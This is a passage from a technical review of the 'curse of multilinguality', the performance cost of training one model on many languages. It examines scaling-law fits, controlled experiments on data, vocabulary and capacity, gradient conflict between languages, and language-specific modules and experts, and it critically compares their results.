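For translation out of English, a task with a share p of the training weight in a network of N parameters did about as well as it would have done alone in a network of p·N parameters. Two equally weighted tasks therefore each performed as if they had about half of the network and shared no parameters. Pairing German with French gave the same result as pairing it with Chinese. The ratio of 0.24 from Longpre and colleagues would give each of two languages the equivalent of about 85% of the network.

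Part of the gap between 50% and 85% may come from the method. Longpre and colleagues' formula has separate terms for text and capacity. The translation formula has only the capacity term, so it counts any remaining shortage of training on a task as a shortage of parameters. Fernandes and colleagues trained for up to a million steps to keep this effect small, and corrected their results for the largest models with the smallest shares. The tasks may also differ in how much they can share. A system that translates out of English has to write in each target language from the same input, and with hundreds of millions of examples it has little left to learn from a second task.

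Translation into English gave much better results, with each task performing well above what its share of the network would suggest. Fernandes and colleagues do not know whether this is because the tasks have the same output language or because a network can share capacity more easily across input languages than across output languages.

Tasks with small shares also did better than the baseline. With 5% of the training, translation from English into German performed like a single-task model with more than 15% of the parameters, and a task into English with the same share performed like one with more than 30%. The other task, with 95% of the training, still effectively had roughly 95% of the network or more. A task with a small share of the training can therefore perform fairly well while reducing the main task's effective parameters by only a few percent. That reduction is close to the minor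 task's share of the training, and far below the half of the network that an equally weighted task would take.

### Number of languages or share of training

The importance of p in translation raises a doubt about how to interpret K. In the experiments behind the law of Longpre and colleagues, every language had an equal share of the training (2% each in a model with 50 languages), so adding languages always reduced the share of each. The factor K^φ could therefore measure the effect of a smaller share just as well as the effect of more languages.

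He, Benhaim and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, group languages into families and hypothesize that the loss on each family depends on its own share of the training data, not on what makes up the rest. If so, a family with 20% of the data does equally well whether the other 80% comes from one family or four. They tested this with more than 100 models, trained on 23 languages from five families. The best shares they found for models with 85 million parameters also worked well for models with 1.2 billion.

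The hypothesis is probably too simple because it leaves out transfer between families, though a family's own share still predicts much of the variation in loss. When Longpre and colleagues fitted this law to their multilingual data, it explained 67% of that variation, while their own law, which weights the text of each partner language separately, explained 98%. On mixtures not used for fitting, the two laws explained 70% and 82%.

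If the share matters, adding languages with small shares should take less compute than the table suggests. Dag and colleagues expanded a model with 32 experts from 50 languages to 200 without making it larger, using temperature sampling, which gives languages with little text a smaller share. Restoring the average loss on the original 50 took 1.92 times the compute, whereas the law with equal shares predicts 3.8 times for a fourfold increase in languages. Most of the extra compute went on bringing the original languages back to their former number of tokens, which required 1.75 times the compute by itself.

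Even then, 32 of the 50 original languages were still worse off than before, which the average didn't show because the others improved by more. A model that matched or improved the loss in all 50 took 2.32 times the original compute. φ and ψ also describe averages, so the penalty for particular languages can be larger even when the average penalty is small.

### Beyond 8 billion parameters

The largest models in these experiments had about 8 billion parameters. Applying the laws to much larger models assumes that the same curves continue, and this assumption matters more the further one extrapolates. A network of 800 billion parameters would have about 12% of the capacity penalty of an 8-billion-parameter one if α is 0.45, but about 40% if α is 0.20, as in the fits for the 420-language mixture.

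Longpre and colleagues tested how well scaling laws extend to larger models by fitting the constants without some of the model sizes, including the largest. Their law with weights for partner languages explained 89% of the variation in the models left out, while the Chinchilla law did worse than guessing the average loss every time. This is encouraging for laws that include the effects of other languages, but the estimates of parameter cost are based on a different law, the one with K.

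A test by Dag and colleagues was less encouraging. Their best law had a typical error of 0.033 on experiments held out from their grid. They then trained a model with 1.15 billion parameters in use per token and 21 billion stored, about twice as large as anything in the grid, on about twice as many tokens. The error rose to 0.173, more than double the 0.080 increase in loss from adding 188 languages to their models without experts. Unless the errors cancel when one prediction is subtracted from another, the law is too inaccurate to show how much the extra languages would raise the loss at the larger size.

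One revision reduced the error inside the grid by 27% but raised it on the larger model, which was outside the grid, from 0.279 to 0.316. It made two changes. The first let the exponent on N vary with the number of languages, which would also make the proportional parameter cost depend on model size. The second let the benefit of extra text depend on N. The error on the larger model fell to 0.173 only when Dag and colleagues accounted for the fact that a model learns less from text each time it is repeated.

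The law with K does not account for repeated text. Its 50-language mixture includes languages with little text, such as Bambara, Ewe and Samoan, which received as many training tokens as English. The model must have seen some of this text repeatedly, and repeated text may place different demands on a network than the same number of new tokens. The estimate that fifty languages need only 2.6 times the parameters of one could therefore be inaccurate for fifty languages with as much fresh text as English, even in networks of the sizes Longpre and colleagues trained.

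## Experiments that separate capacity from data and vocabulary

Scaling laws separate the effect of limited parameters from that of limited text by fitting an equation to many training runs, so the answer depends partly on the choice of equation. An experiment can separate them more directly by adding languages while holding each language's text or vocabulary constant. Results from such experiments conflict. Some found little or no penalty from adding languages in models with more than a billion parameters, while others found a clear penalty in models less than a tenth of that size.

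### From 25 languages to 400

Foroutan and colleagues gave English 40 billion of the 100 billion training tokens in every model. They divided the other 60 billion among 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages, always choosing those with the most text. All the models had 3 billion parameters and the same vocabulary of 131,000 entries, so only the makeup of the other 60 billion tokens changed. They ran the series once with the other languages in their natural proportions and once with temperature sampling at a temperature of 3.3.

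| Other languages | English loss, natural shares | English loss, temperature sampling | English benchmarks, natural shares | English benchmarks, temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4% | 43.8% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1% | 42.4% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

With natural shares, English loss was the same with 400 other languages as with 25, but with temperature sampling it rose each time languages were added, by 0.032 in total. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that rise means the model's probability for the correct English token fell by about 3% on average. The benchmark scores changed by less than two points within each series, and each has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so they can't confirm a change this small.

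The benchmark scores also differ by about seven points between the two series, which is hard to explain. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get more text under natural shares. But that should also have lowered the English loss, which was slightly higher under natural shares with 25 other languages.

Sampling languages by their natural shares makes this an easy test. The languages added after the first 25 have less text than those already there, so they received little of the 60 billion tokens. The result shows that English doesn't get worse when a model trains a little on hundreds of extra languages. It doesn't show whether a model could learn 400 languages well without getting worse at English. Temperature sampling comes closer to testing that because it gives the smaller languages more text, and English did get worse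 in those runs. But the runs also included less text from English's close relatives, and more of the remaining text came from languages with noisy data. Any of these changes could have raised the loss.

The other languages also received less text as the mixture grew, because the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens. Under temperature sampling, their loss rose by up to about 0.1 between 25 and 400 languages. Foroutan and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the earlier languages kept the same number of tokens each time the number of languages doubled, starting with the step from 25 to 50. In this control, the loss stayed stable with natural shares but still rose with temperature sampling, though by less than before, so a shortage of text explains only part of the increase.

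Each comparison in this control covers a single doubling of the number of languages. The law fitted by Longpre and colleagues also predicts almost no change from one doubling if each language keeps its text, so the stable results don't contradict it.

Foroutan and colleagues got a clearer result by varying the amount of English. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss in the other languages held steady until English made up about 40% of the text, and then got worse. In a second version, they kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens in total and added English on top. The loss in those languages hardly changed, even when English reached 135 billion tokens, or 60% of the total. The decline in the first version must therefore have come mostly from having less text in the other languages. Some dilution may still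 have occurred in the second version, because English helps many languages and could have offset it.

Foroutan and colleagues also tried introducing languages in stages, for example by using only English for the first quarter of training. The loss in earlier languages rose whenever new ones were added, then recovered. The final average loss in the languages introduced last was about the same whatever the order. They take this as a sign that interference comes from the network's fixed capacity, but it shows only that the order of training is not the cause.

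They conclude that the number of languages does little harm in itself, and they attribute the damage to finite capacity and to mixtures that overweight languages with poor data. The experiments support the point about mixtures better than the point about poor data, because the runs varied how much text each language had but not how clean it was. Because finite capacity is one of the two causes they name, their view is closer to the usual explanation of the curse than their finding of no significant curse suggests.

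### A penalty without a vocabulary

Kesen and colleagues trained models on pictures of text, and the models got worse as languages were added, even though every language kept its full amount of training. Each language supplied about 7.5 billion image patches, which the models went through about 4.3 times. The scores below are averages over whichever of the original four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian) each test includes. GLUE is in English only.

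| Test | 4 languages, 86 million parameters | 16 languages, 86 million | 16 languages, 307 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 84.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 |
| Finding names in text | 80.7 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| Grammatical parsing | 88.3 | 87.4 | 89.6 |
| XNLI | 75.4 | 72.6 | 78.3 |
| GLUE | 76.2 | 73.3 | 79.6 |

A lack of capacity can explain these losses, unlike a shortage of text or a crowded vocabulary, and the recovery in the larger model fits that explanation. The smaller model has more capacity than its 86 million parameters suggest, because none of them are used for a vocabulary. The smaller version of XLM-R has only about as many parameters outside its vocabulary. But a pixel model also has to learn to recognize text in images. When Kesen and colleagues tested what each layer had learned, the representation of simple features such as sentence length kept improving through roughly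 the first quarter of the 12-layer models. That leaves less of the network for the languages, so a model that reads ordinary tokens might handle more languages at the same size.

The loss was uneven across tasks. Within GLUE, the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 37.5 to 33.3, and accuracy on one inference task fell from 80.5% to 73.9%. Accuracy on sentiment classification stayed at 90.0%, and the score for rating sentence similarity stayed at 86.2. The inference result varied by nearly three points between fine-tuning runs, so part of that drop may be noise.

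Kesen and colleagues pretrained each model only once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between identical runs. The eight-language results are somewhat reassuring, since their GLUE scores of 75.3 and 75.6 lie between those for four languages and sixteen. In topic classification, however, one of the eight-language models averaged 84.0 on the original languages, almost the same as the four-language model. The researchers also chose each model's checkpoint by testing it on all of that model's languages. The sixteen-language checkpoint was therefore a compromise among sixteen languages, which may have slightly lowered its scores on the original four.

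### Why capping the data does not isolate capacity

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* reports a steeper decline in a far smaller network, with 1.49 million parameters. The model reads a word one character at a time and writes its standard form, turning "tmrw" into "tomorrow". The researcher used twelve datasets, two of which mix a pair of languages, and trained 390 models on random subsets of one to twelve of them. The score is

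(a − c)/(1 − c)

where a is the share of words the model gets right and c is the share it would get right by copying every word unchanged. Copying scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

Averaged over ten of the datasets, the score was 0.312 for models trained on one language. It peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell to 0.191 with twelve, 40% below the peak. The drop looks large partly because most words need no correction. In English, about 8% of the training words need correction, and the score fell from 0.384 to 0.088. If the test set is similar, the share of words that were correct fell from roughly 95% to 93%.

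By contrast, in the other two languages, Spanish and Italian, the model did better with partners than without, although it did worse than copying whatever the number of languages. Spanish and Italian had the fewest examples of words that need changing, about 550 and 920, so they seem to have gained from sharing for the same reason as the languages with little text in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

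The researcher then repeated the experiment with total training data capped, so that a model for twelve languages saw no more data than a model for one. The decline grew to about 52%. The researcher presents this as evidence that the original decline had nothing to do with the amount of data. But under a cap, each added language leaves less data for the others. With an even split, each of twelve languages gets a twelfth of the data as well as a smaller share of the network. A shortage of either examples or parameters would make the decline steeper, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

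The version without a cap has a related weakness. Each language kept all its examples, but training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 words, or about 2 million words. The twelve datasets together contain about 288,000 words, so a model trained on all of them could go through each one about seven times. A model trained on English alone could go through its 35,000 words up to 58 times, although many runs may have stopped earlier because they were no longer improving. To isolate capacity, an experiment would have to fix both the number of examples per language and the number of passes through them, as Kesen and colleagues did.

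### The same documents in four languages

Fixing the total number of training tokens does not always reveal a penalty for adding languages. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language*, used a language model to translate about 54 million English web documents into French, German and Spanish. They then trained four models, each with 1.3 billion parameters and 515 billion training tokens, on one, two, three and all four languages. The scores are average accuracies over several benchmarks in each language.

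| Training languages | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.6 | – | – |
| English, French | 54.9 | 39.8 | – |
| English, French, German | 54.4 | 38.6 | 37.1 |
| English, French, German, Spanish | 54.6 | 38.5 | 37.6 |

Wang and colleagues see no significant curse in these results. The English scores are remarkably stable, even though the four-language model trained on roughly 114 billion tokens of English and the English-only model on 515 billion. But the dataset had only 63 billion tokens of English, so the English-only model went through them about eight times. The later passes probably taught it little, in which case replacing them with text in other languages would have done little harm to its English scores.

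The translations also make sharing unusually easy. A French version of an English document adds French words and grammar but hardly any new facts. Ordinary French text would also contain facts about French towns and politicians, which the network would have to store. The experiment is therefore a better test of how much capacity the network needs for another language's words and grammar than of how much it needs for everything it learns from text in that language.

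French lost 1.2 points when German was added, more than English lost at any step. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so that may be due to chance. Some benchmarks also leave little room for a decline. The four-language model scored 49.75% in English on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, about what guessing would give.

### Cleaner text

The last study used educational documents to get high-quality text. *ÜberWeb*, cited earlier by its subtitle, tests how much quality matters, and comes from DatologyAI, a data-curation company.

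Its controlled experiments used 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 60 billion tokens of English and one of thirteen other languages. Curating the English text (selecting and filtering it for quality) improved results in twelve of the thirteen languages, with an average relative gain of 3.9%. Curating the other language's text improved English results by 1.2% on average. Adapting the curation to each language raised scores in that language by as much as 16.9% over the uncurated baseline.

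These gains show that poor text in one language can reduce a model's performance in another. They don't show how much adding a language reduces performance, because the experiments changed the quality of the text but kept the number of languages at two. An English-only model trained on equally clean text might also have improved, and the gap between it and the bilingual model could have remained. These experiments therefore don't establish DatologyAI's claim that poor data, rather than limited capacity, causes many of the reported losses.

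The two explanations are compatible. A model trained on noisy text may use parameters to fit spam, misspellings and mislabelled languages. Cleaning the text would then free those parameters for useful material, so better curation would reduce the curse even if limited capacity caused it.

### The cost of a shared vocabulary

A multilingual vocabulary can make a model worse even if the model trains on only one language. Longpre and colleagues showed this by training one-language models in English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, some with a vocabulary built for their own language and others with a multilingual one. They estimated the lowest loss each kind of model could reach with a given amount of computation, using a loss measure designed to be insensitive to the vocabulary. That loss was higher with the multilingual vocabulary, so those models needed more computation to do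 equally well.

These models each trained on a single language, so interference between languages can't explain the extra computation they needed. The likely reason is that fewer vocabulary entries suit any one language, while the parameters for the rest go largely unused. Models that used the multilingual vocabulary and trained on many languages also needed extra computation, and the increase was largest for English. Longpre and colleagues suggest that English gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

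Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about finished models in *How Good Is Your Tokenizer?*. They compared multilingual and monolingual models in nine languages on five tasks. To explain the differences, they trained new monolingual models on the same text with either a monolingual or a multilingual tokenizer. The choice of tokenizer mattered about as much as the amount of training text. In languages that the multilingual vocabulary covered well, multilingual models performed almost as well as monolingual ones. Giving a multilingual model a tokenizer built for the target language improved nearly every result.

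Comparisons between a multilingual model and an ordinary English one, such as XLM-R and RoBERTa, therefore include the disadvantage of a multilingual vocabulary. Experiments that use one vocabulary throughout avoid this problem because the disadvantage is roughly the same for every model and cancels out. Foroutan and colleagues did this, as did Longpre and colleagues when they fitted the law for the number of languages.

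### Do size, data and task explain the disagreement?

The table lists the main experiments by model size. It includes two from earlier sections because they also kept the text per language constant.

| Study | Parameters | Languages | Held fixed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexical Normalization* | 1.5 million | 1 to 12 | Examples per language | Score 40% below its peak |
| *Lexical Normalization*, capped | 1.5 million | 1 to 12 | Total examples | Score about 52% below its peak |
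| Chang and colleagues | Up to 45 million | 1 to 11 | Text and tokenization of the target language | Like losing 63% of a billion tokens, in the largest models |
| Kesen and colleagues | 86 million | 4 to 16 | Training per language, no vocabulary | 0.9 to 3.3 points |
| Dag and colleagues, one expert | 93 to 590 million | 12 to 200 | Text per language | Loss higher by 0.080 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1 to 4 | Total tokens, content of the documents | None in English, about 1.3 points in French |
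| Foroutan and colleagues, natural shares | 3 billion | 25 to 400, plus English | English text, total tokens, vocabulary | No change in English loss |
| Foroutan and colleagues, temperature sampling | 3 billion | 25 to 400, plus English | English text, total tokens, vocabulary | English loss higher by 0.032 |

The penalties are in different units, so we can't rank them precisely, but the clearest ones come from models with fewer than 600 million parameters. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence that size matters, because the other conditions change less. In Kesen and colleagues' study, a larger model recovered the loss, and in Chang and colleagues' experiments, the penalty shrank as models grew.

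Translation shows the same pattern. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2023), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, found that interference depends mainly on model size, the amount of data and each language pair's share of that data. Severe interference occurred mainly when the model was very small for its data, and standard models with fewer than a billion parameters avoided most of it.

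Foroutan and colleagues found a penalty with one sampling rule and not with the other. Both sets of models had 3 billion parameters, so the difference came from the mixture rather than from size. Length of training doesn't explain the results by itself either. If capacity were the main limit, the penalty should be clearest in models trained on the most text for their size. Yet English held up for Wang and colleagues, who used about 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 33 for Foroutan and colleagues. The repeated and translated documents are a plausible reason, because they left the network with much less to store than the number of tokens suggests.

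Some tests can miss a small penalty. Kesen and colleagues would have found no curse in English if they had tested only sentiment. Benchmark averages can also hide a small penalty. Going from one language to four would raise the capacity term in Longpre and colleagues' law by about 16%, but that term is a small part of the loss in a model with over a billion parameters. The effect could easily be lost in averages that move by a point for other reasons. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the mild penalty that Longpre and colleagues measured, using loss, in models trained on the same amount of text in every language.

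## Interference inside the network and the effect of language-specific modules

Languages may interfere with each other because the network has too few parameters or because their updates conflict, and comparing the scores of finished models doesn't show which. To find the cause, researchers have compared the updates that different languages produce. They have also given each language its own parameters to see how much of the penalty disappears.

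### Gradient conflict

At each training step, the algorithm calculates how steeply the loss would rise if each parameter increased. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the update moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

Take a network with two parameters, where the gradient of the French loss is (3, 1) and that of the Russian loss is (−2, 1). Decreasing the second parameter lowers both losses, but decreasing the first lowers the French loss and raises the Russian one. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures how well they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here it is

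(3 × (−2) + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √5) ≈ −0.71

Researchers call a negative cosine a gradient conflict. With a step size of 0.01, an update on French alone lowers the French loss by about 0.10 and raises the Russian loss by 0.05. An update on both languages together lowers the French loss by 0.05 and leaves the Russian loss unchanged.

If each language has its own copy of the first parameter and they share only the second, the cosine becomes 0.14, and a joint update lowers the French loss by 0.11 and the Russian loss by 0.06. Language-specific modules work on this principle. Their success is hard to interpret because, as in this example, the private copy both removes the conflict and adds a parameter.

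A negative cosine between two languages' gradients doesn't prove that the network is too small. If some setting of the parameters suits both languages, the conflict may only slow training down. When training reaches the lowest joint loss for two equally weighted languages, their gradients cancel exactly, so the cosine is −1 unless both gradients are zero.

### Private parameters in bilingual models

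In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, Wang and colleagues trained small 8-layer models on Wikipedia text. Some models learned one language, and others learned English plus Arabic, French, Russian, Hindi, Swahili or Telugu. Early in training, English gradients had negative cosine similarity with both Arabic and French gradients, while gradients from two English batches had positive cosine similarity.

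The researchers then froze the bilingual models and learned a mask for each language, which switched off as many parameters as possible while preserving performance in that language. The masks of different languages were more alike in the lower layers than in the upper ones. They were also more alike in attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, than in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Most of the parameters that were most important for Arabic were also important for English, but English still used most of the parameters that Arabic needed least. The shared network had therefore developed some language-specific parameters, although it wasn't designed to.

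Next they gave each language its own copies of some layers, or its own adapters, which are small blocks inserted into every layer. The scores below are averages over the non-English languages, with each model fine-tuned and tested in the same language.

| Model | Finding names | Parts of speech | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 |
| Bilingual, all layers shared | 84.7 | 88.4 | 58.6 |
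| Private feed-forward layers | 86.5 | 90.5 | 60.9 |
| Private attention layers | 84.8 | 89.6 | 59.4 |
| Private adapters | 85.0 | 89.6 | 59.6 |
| One shared adapter per position | 84.8 | 88.5 | 59.1 |
| Private adapters, meta-learned | 86.1 | 90.3 | 61.4 |

The drop from the first row to the second has several possible causes. The bilingual models had to divide 32,000 vocabulary entries between two languages, and they probably trained on less text in each. But all the bilingual models had the same vocabulary and training schedule, and private feed-forward layers still recovered 68% to 82% of the drop. Private attention layers recovered less, which fits the evidence from the masks. However, the feed-forward layers hold about twice as many parameters as the attention layers, so copying them added more storage.

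The shared adapters used as much computation per token as the private ones but barely improved the scores, so the extra computation can't explain much of the benefit of private parameters.

Private feed-forward layers made transfer between languages much worse. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on English examples and tested it in the other language, the score for finding names fell from 57.4 to 13.8. Fine-tuning had probably adapted the English layers to the task but not the other language's layers. Private adapters avoided this problem, scoring 57.0.

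The last row of the table shows the same adapters trained with a form of meta-learning instead. The algorithm takes a trial step on the shared parameters, measures the resulting loss in both languages, and adjusts the adapter so that such steps reduce the loss more. This raised the score for finding names from 85.0 to 86.1, and to 61.5 when the model had to transfer from English. The number of parameters and the computation per token stayed the same, so the gains came from the change in training.

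Wang and colleagues also found that a model trained on English and Russian was worse at finding names in English text (75.8) than one trained on English and French (78.6). Cutting the French or Russian text to 100,000 sentences changed the English scores by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The harm to English may therefore depend little on how much text the other language has, but without an English-only model, the comparison doesn't show how large that harm is.

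### Reducing conflict without adding parameters

If conflicting updates cause some of the penalty, changing the updates should reduce it without making the network larger. *Gradient Vaccine* (Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2020) tested this in translation. The researchers first measured conflict between the gradients for different languages, in networks of 375 million parameters that translated between English and 25 other languages. They computed the gradients on the same 3,000 sentences in every language, so differences in content could not explain any conflict.

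Languages from the same family had the most similar gradients. Gradients agreed less in translation out of English than into English. This matches the finding by Fernandes and colleagues that translation tasks out of English behave almost as if they shared no parameters.

The researchers also trained a smaller network on eight languages and report that the patterns were more evident there than in a larger one. They conclude that languages compete for capacity in a small network, which causes more conflict. However, this conclusion rests on comparing heat maps of the cosines by eye for two network sizes. Training with smaller batches also made the gradients less similar, so the cosines depend on more than network size.

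*Gradient Vaccine* builds on an earlier method called gradient surgery. When two gradients conflict, gradient surgery removes from each the part that points against the other. In the two-parameter example, the French gradient becomes (1, 2) and the Russian one becomes (−0.5, 1.5). A step on their sum lowers the French loss by 0.05, as before, but now also lowers the Russian loss by 0.025. Gradient Vaccine keeps a running average, in each layer, of the cosine between the gradients of each pair of languages. When a cosine falls below its average, the method adjusts one of the gradients to raise it back to that average. It can therefore act on pairs such as French and Spanish, whose gradients may agree less than usual without conflicting.

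In a test with four languages, a network dedicated to translating from English into French scored 41.8 on BLEU. An ordinary shared network scored 37.2, and *Gradient Vaccine* raised this to 39.3. For French and Czech, the two languages with plenty of data, it recovered 32% to 50% of the loss from sharing, translating both to and from English, without adding parameters. On the 25 languages, the paper attributes the remaining gap to limited capacity, but doesn't test this by enlarging the network.

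Gradient conflict also occurs in much larger models. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, fine-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight languages. In Llama-3-8B, the gradient cosines often became negative. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which is better at multilingual tasks, they were mostly positive, with occasional sharp conflicts. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine how much languages conflict.

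The conflicts occurred mostly in certain layers, often the earliest or the last. This fits earlier studies that Hoang and colleagues cite, which found that these layers specialize by language while the middle ones serve all languages. Hoang and colleagues therefore resolved conflicts separately within blocks of parameters, using three existing methods, including gradient surgery. Average scores in the eight languages were 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on balanced languages.

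Resolving conflicts across the whole network worked about as well as resolving them locally, but it needed 86 gigabytes of memory instead of 61 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuning data consisted of only 1,630 examples, translated into each language, so the study doesn't show how much conflict harms a model learning its languages from scratch.

Developers can also separate languages within the parameters a network already has. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2022), in *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks*, used a multilingual version of BERT with 144 attention heads. For each of seven languages, they removed the least important heads until grammatical parsing accuracy fell to 95% of its original level. They then fine-tuned the model, restricting each language to its remaining heads.

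Giving each language its own subnetwork raised the average parsing score across 74 languages, most of them not used in fine-tuning, from 37.6 to 40.4. The model stored no additional parameters, and each language used fewer than before. But with a meta-learning method, fixed subnetworks no longer helped, scoring 39.3 against 39.7 for the full network. Subnetworks adjusted during training scored 39.9. These scores mainly measure how well the model adapts to new languages, so they are weaker evidence about interference among the languages it trained on.

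### How X-MOD uses language-specific modules

Pfeiffer and colleagues built X-MOD, a model that gives each language its own parameters from the start of pretraining. Each of its 12 layers has attention and feed-forward components that all languages share, followed by a separate module for each language. A module reduces the 768 numbers that represent a token to 384 and expands them back to 768. Each language's modules total about 7 million parameters, while the shared part of the model, including the vocabulary, has 270 million.

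The text's language is known and determines which module is used, so the model doesn't have to learn how to choose. A Swahili sentence passes through the shared vocabulary and then, in every layer, through the shared components and the Swahili module. Training on that sentence updates the shared parameters and the Swahili modules but leaves the Finnish modules unchanged.

With 75 languages, X-MOD stores about 795 million parameters but uses only 277 million for each token. The fully shared model in the comparison has one set of modules for all languages, so it stores and uses 277 million. Both models do the same computation per token and have the same number of trained parameters for each language.

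As the number of languages rose from 13 to 75, the fully shared model got worse, while X-MOD held steady or improved slightly. This happened whether or not the researchers trained the models for longer to keep the number of examples per language constant. The table shows average scores for the models trained on 60 languages with longer training.

| Test | Fully shared | X-MOD |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 58.8 | 62.8 |
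| XNLI | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Question answering, XQuAD | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Question answering, MLQA | 64.2 | 66.7 |

The private parameters make up only 2.5% of those each language uses. This small amount of private storage, far less than under the equal-partition baseline, was enough to prevent the decline. However, the study had no single-language models for comparison, so X-MOD may already have lost some performance at 13 languages.

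Modules bring little benefit when there are few languages and training is short. With 13 languages and 125,000 updates, the fully shared model was slightly ahead. After 250,000 updates, the modular model, X-MOD, was ahead in English and had almost caught up in the other languages. Modules probably need longer training because each one learns only from text in its own language, while a shared module learns from text in every language.

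Adding language-specific parameters after pretraining did not stop scores from falling as the number of languages increased. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained a fully shared model for 100,000 updates, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each language for another 25,000. The scores closely followed those of a fully shared model without adapters. The researchers caution that dividing the training steps differently might work better.

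To add a new language to a finished X-MOD, the researchers froze the shared parameters and trained a new module and a new vocabulary of 30,000 entries, about 30 million parameters in all. The model was about as accurate on XNLI in the new language as in languages included in pretraining. Performance in the existing languages could not get worse because none of the parameters they use had changed.

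### Separate experts for groups of languages

Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, went further and trained separate networks, which they call X-ELM. Each network began as a copy of XGLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained on 30 languages. They grouped 16 of those languages by linguistic similarity and trained one copy, or expert, on each group. At test time, the language of the text determines which expert runs.

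The researchers compared eight experts, each trained on two languages, with a single copy of the model trained on all 16. Together the experts store 13.6 billion parameters but use only 1.7 billion for a given text. The total training was the same, so with a budget of 10.5 billion tokens each expert received about 1.3 billion.

They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing evenly among 12 tokens. Average perplexity was 12.97 for the single model and 12.19 for the experts. With twice the training, the figures were 12.68 and 11.77. The paper's reported average gain of 1.20 compares experts trained on 21 billion tokens with a single model trained on 10.5 billion.

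The experts did better in all 16 languages, but the gains were uneven. At the smaller budget, perplexity fell from 14.28 to 11.25 in Hindi and only from 12.88 to 12.78 in English. Each expert received the same number of tokens, so languages with less text may have had more training than in the single model. Consistent with this, when an algorithm instead sorted documents by their words into eight groups of about equal size, average perplexity fell by only 0.27 and results in Hindi got slightly worse. Some of the benefit attributed to separate parameters may therefore come from a different mixture of training text.

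Giving each language its own expert was usually worse than pairing languages. The sixteen single-language experts had twice as many parameters in total as the eight bilingual ones, and languages could not interfere with each other after the split. Yet the bilingual experts had lower perplexity in every language except Swahili, which shared its expert with the distantly related Vietnamese. For the other languages, the benefit of training with a partner outweighed the interference.

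The perplexity improvements hardly carried over to other tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the bilingual experts scored 57.8% on choosing the right ending for a story, and the single model scored 56.1%. On XNLI, the experts scored 44.2% and the single model 44.3%. On judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, both scored slightly below the 50% that guessing would give.

### Storage, computation and easier training

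Private modules and experts could help by adding storage, allowing more computation per token, or making training easier. The table compares changes that add storage with changes that don't. The mixture-of-experts result is from Dag and colleagues, as described earlier.

| Change | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-MOD instead of a shared module, 60 languages | 690 million instead of 277 million | Same | Finding names: 58.8 to 62.8 |
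| Eight experts instead of one model | 13.6 billion instead of 1.7 billion | Same | Perplexity: 12.97 to 12.19 |
| Mixture of 32 experts instead of one | Many more | About the same | Loss from adding 188 languages: 0.080 to 0.014 |
| *Gradient Vaccine* | Same | Same | BLEU, English to French: 37.2 to 39.3 |
| Meta-learned adapters instead of ordinary ones | Same | Same | Finding names: 85.0 to 86.1 |
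| Subnetworks of attention heads | Same | Fewer | Parsing: 37.6 to 40.4 |

The first three changes improved performance with little or no extra computation per token, so computation can't explain the gains. The obvious alternative is storage. The mixture-of-experts result is the best evidence for this, because a router, rather than the language of the text, determined which experts processed each token.

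The last three changes support the alternative explanation that private parameters help by making training easier. They improved performance without adding storage, either by changing the updates or by keeping some of them apart. Private modules also keep updates apart, so part of their benefit probably comes from reduced conflict. The failure of adapters added after pretraining is consistent with this explanation, because conflicting updates had already shaped the shared parameters. But it is also consistent with the storage explanation, since language-specific material might already have taken up space in the shared parameters that could not be freed while they were frozen.

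The timing of the penalty suggests that a shortage of storage causes more of it than conflict does. In the bilingual models, conflict was most evident early in training, but the 200-language model of Dag and colleagues fell behind their 12-language model only later. If conflict caused most of the penalty, we might expect the penalty to appear early, whereas a shortage of storage should matter more as the network fills up. This argument is only suggestive because it combines results from two very different kinds of model.

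The private parameters in X-MOD and X-ELM both add storage and separate the languages, so comparing these models with shared ones cannot distinguish the two effects. A cleaner test would add storage without separating the languages, for example by assigning tokens to experts by a fixed rule unrelated to language. If the penalty disappeared, storage would be the explanation. If it remained until each language had its own experts, conflict between languages would be the more likely cause.

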